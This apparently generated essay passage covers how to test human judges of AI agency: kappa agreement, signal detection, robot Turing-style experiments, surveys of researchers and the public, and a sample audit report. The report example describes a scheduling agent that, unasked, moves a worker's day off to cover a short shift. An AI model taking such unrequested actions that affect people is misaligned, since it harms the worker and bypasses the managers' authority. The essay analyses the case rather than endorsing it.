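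Verschure argues that if a system can't be audited this way, nobody can show that it has the capacities accountability depends on, so its designer remains accountable. This gives a company that wants to blame its software a reason to let auditors examine it. But a company that wants its product seen as a tool can keep the verdict undetermined by refusing access. A judge who reaches a verdict of "undetermined" should therefore report which process she wanted to examine, what access she needed and who refused it.

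## Testing the judges and reporting a verdict

A careful judge with good access to a system may still judge badly. We can't check her verdicts on free will, because there are no known answers to compare them with. But we can test whether judges agree with each other, whether a judge agrees with her own earlier verdicts, and how well she does on easier questions with known answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

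Suppose Ruth and Omar each read 200 logs of AI agents at work and say whether the agent in each log chose to do what it did. They give the same answer for 170 logs, or 85%, but each of them says "no" 180 times, and two people who say "no" that often will usually agree whatever the logs contain.

| | Omar says "yes" | Omar says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says "yes" | 5 | 15 |
| Ruth says "no" | 15 | 165 |

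If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say "no" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "yes" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two judges get from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so Ruth and Omar do only slightly better than chance. Omar agrees on only five of the 20 actions that Ruth calls choices. If an office investigated only the actions judged to be choices, which actions it investigated would depend mostly on who read the logs.

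Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If Ruth and Omar agreed on 85% of the logs but each said "yes" half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. A test set should therefore contain plenty of plausible choices as well as obvious non-choices, and a report should give the counts with kappa. Statisticians disagree about how high kappa needs to be. Fleiss's kappa covers larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha covers panels in which some judges skipped cases.

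The same calculation can measure how consistent Ruth's own answers are. She reads the logs again a month later, in a new order and with the agents' names changed so that she is less likely to remember her answers. She then reads them a third time, with each action described in terms of computation instead of goals. If her answers match well after a month but poorly after the wording changes, the wording is probably responsible. Most of the experiments on shifting standards could not show this for any one judge.

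The direction of the changes matters too. If Ruth changes 16 answers, eight in each direction, she is probably inconsistent on hard cases. If 15 of the 16 go from "yes" to "no", she has either changed her standard or come to see the cases differently.

High agreement can also come from a shared bias. If Ruth and Omar both say "yes" whenever an agent writes that it is relieved and "no" otherwise, their kappa will be 1, even if the agents only copied the phrase from human writing. Two engineers who assume that programs never choose will both say "no" every time, and their kappa will be undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Choosing judges with different backgrounds makes a shared bias less likely. A tester can also give the judges two versions of each log, one with the emotional language removed, and see whether their verdicts change together.

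### Questions with a known answer

To find out whether a judge is accurate as well as consistent, a tester needs cases with known answers. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, asked people whether a human or a program was controlling a robot. Pairs of participants sat in separate cabins, each beside an iCub humanoid robot. Coloured shapes appeared on a screen. The participant pressed a button for one colour and the robot pressed one for another, according to Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game*. Sometimes the person in the other cabin controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes a program did.

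Participants could judge only by the timing of the presses. According to the Italian Institute of Technology's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, the program slightly varied an average human response profile. Its reaction times fell within the human range but were distributed differently from a person's. After 100 trials, participants guessed who or what had controlled the robot.

Participants recognised a human controller more often than chance. When the program was in control, they guessed correctly about 50% of the time, as Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the "Turing test" fools human subjects*. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that people are sensitive to signs of humanness in timing, and that the programmed robot had passed a nonverbal version of the Turing test.

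Individual judges can differ a lot in accuracy. In *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* (2025), participants played a mirror game in virtual reality, in which one partner copies the other's movements, and judged whether their partner was a human or a computer model. They were right about 74% of the time, but two participants were always right and six were wrong more often than not. A panel's average can therefore hide unreliable judges. The researchers suspect participants noticed that the model couldn't sustain rapid changes in speed. That cue would disappear with a better model, and it has no obvious connection with agency.

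Judges also sometimes mistake people for machines. *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor* (Lortie and Guitton, 2011) analysed conversations in which this happened at the Loebner Prize, a competition in which judges chat with people and programs. Almost everyone would accept that these people had agency, so a judge who used "seems human" as a test of agency would have missed clear cases.

Judges who score far below 50% are not just guessing. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with its persona human more often than they did real people. To be wrong so consistently, the interrogators must have been responding to some real difference between the model and the people, but they misread it. Jones and Bergen also expect results to change quickly as people's expectations of machines change, so testers should replace old test cases regularly.

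Success at recognising a hidden person carries over only partly to judging agency. A judge who succeeds can pick up subtle signs in behaviour and link them to the right cause. But telling a human from a program doesn't settle whether a program can be an agent, which is what the judge has to decide. A judge who trained on the robot task might learn to answer "not an agent" whenever she detects a program.

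*Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes an earlier experiment in which a robot looked towards a stimulus either after a fixed delay or after a delay taken from recordings of a person's key presses. Participants had to pick out the human-controlled version. Those who answered correctly had recognised human timing, but nobody was controlling the robot or making choices while the recorded version ran.

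For judges of AI agents, a tester should choose a question closer to the conditions in the judges' standard. The two office agents that kept the rule about colleagues' bookings would suit this test, because one weighed the rule while a filter simply blocked the other's commands. The tester could collect 100 logs from each, remove any line that mentions the filter, and ask the judge which kind of agent produced each log. If the judge can't tell them apart, she should not base verdicts about causal control on logs like these. If she can, she has shown that she can recognise causal control in such agents, but not that causal control is enough for free will.

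### Separating ability from threshold

A judge who starts saying "yes" less often may have become worse at recognising the property, or she may now want stronger evidence. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two rates, measured on cases where the answer is known. The hit rate, *H*, is how often she says "yes" when the system has the property, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often she says it when the system doesn't.

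The theory assumes that each log gives the judge an impression of a certain strength. Systems with the property produce stronger impressions on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The judge says "yes" when an impression is stronger than her threshold. Her sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Her threshold, *c*, is its distance from the point halfway between them, so a neutral threshold is 0 and a stricter one is positive:

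*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, −0.84 for 20% and −1.64 for 5%. Suppose a judge takes the same test in March and September, with equal numbers of systems that have the property and systems that lack it:

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Threshold (*c*) |
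|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| September | 50% | 5% | 72.5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

She can tell the two kinds of system apart almost as well as before, but her threshold has risen by 0.82 standard deviations, so looking only at her correct answers would wrongly suggest that she had become a worse judge. A shift that large is unlikely to be due to chance with 100 cases of each kind, but it could well be with ten of each.

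The change also affects how strongly her verdicts count as evidence. In March, a "yes" multiplied the odds that the system had the property by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a "no" cut them to a quarter. In September, a "yes" multiplies them by 10, but a "no" only cuts them to about half. A reader who doesn't know she has become stricter will put too much weight on her "no".

Without known answers, the tester would see only that the judge's "yes" answers had fallen from 50% to 27.5%. The same fall would occur if the judge had kept her March standard but moved to a set of systems in which only one in eight had the property. To tell which happened, the tester can mix known-answer logs with the real ones on both dates, without telling the judge which are which. If her threshold rises on the known cases, it has probably risen on the others too, provided the two sets look alike to her.

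The calculation can't show whether the judge had a good reason to raise her threshold, such as false alarms becoming more harmful. It also can't show whether she wants more evidence for the same conditions or has added a new one, a problem that also arose with the blue dots. If she has begun to look for signs of feeling, and these are unrelated to whether an agent has a goal, her sensitivity to goals should also fall. But tiredness could have the same effect, so she should still give reasons for her answers.

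The same method helps interpret the robot experiment. Suppose participants said "human" in 60% of the sessions with a human controller. If they also said it in 50% of the program's sessions, their sensitivity was 0.25, which is low but above chance. If they said it in 60% of the program's sessions, their sensitivity was zero, and they did well with human controllers only because they tended to say "human". Popular Science reports that participants mistook the program for a human more than 50% of the time, while Wells gives about 50%, so the two accounts could imply different sensitivities.

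Some experiments can't measure sensitivity. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (2011), participants judged whether a human or a computer was behind a virtual character's gaze. The researchers varied how often the character looked where the participant looked, and described the supposed person as naïve, cooperative or competitive. A computer always controlled the character, so the experiment could show what leads people to say "human" but not how well they can tell humans from computers.

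### Experts and the public

A possible alternative to testing judges is to ask experts. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They described free will as the capacity for "forming intentions and freely making decisions", and asked for the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have it. They asked the same about "motivation and action", which means having desires and other motivational states and acting on them. This is close to List's intentional agency.

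| Earliest year | Free will (researchers / public) | Motivation and action (researchers / public) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10% / 10% | 26% / 14% |
| 2034 | 30% / 28% | 44% / 35% |
| 2100 or later | 35% / 27% | 24% / 24% |
| Never | 25% / 35% | 6% / 27% |

The researchers disagreed about free will almost as much as they could have. Two researchers picked at random had about a 28% chance of having given the same answer, compared with 25% if everyone had chosen among the four answers at random. The chance was also about 28% for a researcher and a member of the public. Expertise in AI therefore did not produce a shared view of free will, though researchers were much less likely than the public to say that AI will never have motivation.

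The two groups also differed on what agency requires. Free will was a requirement for 50% of the researchers and 72% of the public, and subjective experience was a requirement for 27% of the researchers and 45% of the public. A researcher and a member of the public could therefore both deny that an AI system is an agent but disagree about what it lacks.

Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and members of the public how confident people would need to be that an AI system has subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 65% among researchers and 67% among the public, but a quarter of each group would accept about 40% or less, and another quarter wanted 80% or more. In both groups, the median estimate of the chance that humans could tell whether an AI system has subjective experience was 60%, so many respondents doubted that anyone could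 judge this reliably.

These results have several limitations. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, and they specialised in machine learning, not philosophy. AI agents have also improved a great deal since 2024. The description of free will contains the word "freely", so respondents had to decide for themselves what freedom requires. Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers about AI minds depend on wording, since people seem more sceptical when a question emphasises pain or emotion.

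A more recent survey, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), uses "agency" in a different sense. It concludes that Americans see generative AI as having limited agency, partly because only 28.9% think it can operate in the public's best interest and 24.5% think it is transparent. But a system could pursue a goal effectively while acting against the public interest and hiding how it works, so these answers are better evidence of how far people trust AI than of whether they think it is an agent.

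In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, more than three quarters of each group said the views of technical AI researchers are very or extremely important for deciding whether a system has subjective experience. Just over half said this about philosophers of mind. Technical researchers are well placed to find out how a system produces its behaviour, but that knowledge doesn't tell them which conditions to apply.

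A verdict can depend more on the choice of conditions than on the evidence. *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* assesses the evidence for consciousness in the language models of 2024 from several theoretical perspectives. It reports decent evidence for consciousness under perspectives that emphasise complex thought or human-like qualities, and strong evidence against it under those that emphasise biology or having a body. An average across such perspectives depends heavily on how each is weighted. A report on agency or free will should likewise give a separate verdict for each set of conditions, so that readers can find the one that matches their own view.

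### What a report should state

Suppose a warehouse uses an AI agent to schedule shifts. One night shift was a worker short, and the agent moved someone's day off to fill it, which nobody had asked it to do. The worker complained, and the company asked two judges whether the agent had chosen to do this. Their report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent choose to move the day off, and does it have free will? |
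| Conditions | List's three: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. We do not require consciousness or goals of its own. |
| Threshold, set on 1 June before testing | The agent moves a day off in at least 15 of 20 runs with a short shift and at most 1 of 20 with a full one, and no fixed rule explains the results equally well. |
| Access | We read the full log and ran the agent on altered schedules. The supplier refused to show us the code that proposes changes. |
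| Evidence | The agent moved a day off in 17 of 20 runs with a short shift and in none with a full one. In 20 further runs someone was available for overtime, and it offered overtime instead in 16. We did not count its own explanation. |
| Agreement | We gave the same answer for 68 of 80 logged actions (κ = 0.70). One of us repeated the task after four weeks (κ = 0.75) and then with technical descriptions (κ = 0.50). In the technical version, 18 of the 20 changed answers went from "yes" to "no". |
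| Known-answer test | With 50 logs from agents that compare options and 50 from fixed scripts, each of us had 80% hits and 20% false alarms (*d*′ = 1.68, *c* = 0). |
| Verdict | The short shift made the difference to what the agent did: yes. Free will by List's conditions: undetermined. Free will if no human may stand behind the agent's goals: no. |
| What would settle it | The supplier's code may contain the rule "offer overtime, and if nobody is available, move the first day off". If it does, our second verdict becomes "no". If it doesn't, we would test whether the model compares the options. |

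The "yes" and the "undetermined" are compatible, because a fixed rule could also make the agent respond to a short shift. The agreement entry shows that one judge was much less willing to see a choice when she read a technical description of the same actions, so the company should be cautious about any verdict that rests on her reading of the logs. The verdict on the short shift is more secure, because it rests on counts that anyone can repeat.

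Judges need the option of answering "undetermined", because a judge limited to "yes" or "no" will give a verdict even when she lacks the access needed to decide. But she could also use that option to avoid ever being wrong. A tester can check for this by giving her logs with known answers, some complete and others missing the lines needed to decide. She should reach a verdict on most of the complete logs and answer "undetermined" for most of the others. If she answers "undetermined" for 45 of 50 complete logs, missing access doesn't explain her failure to decide.

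Without waiting for the supplier's code, the company can give the worker her day off back and require the agent to ask a manager before it moves another day off.
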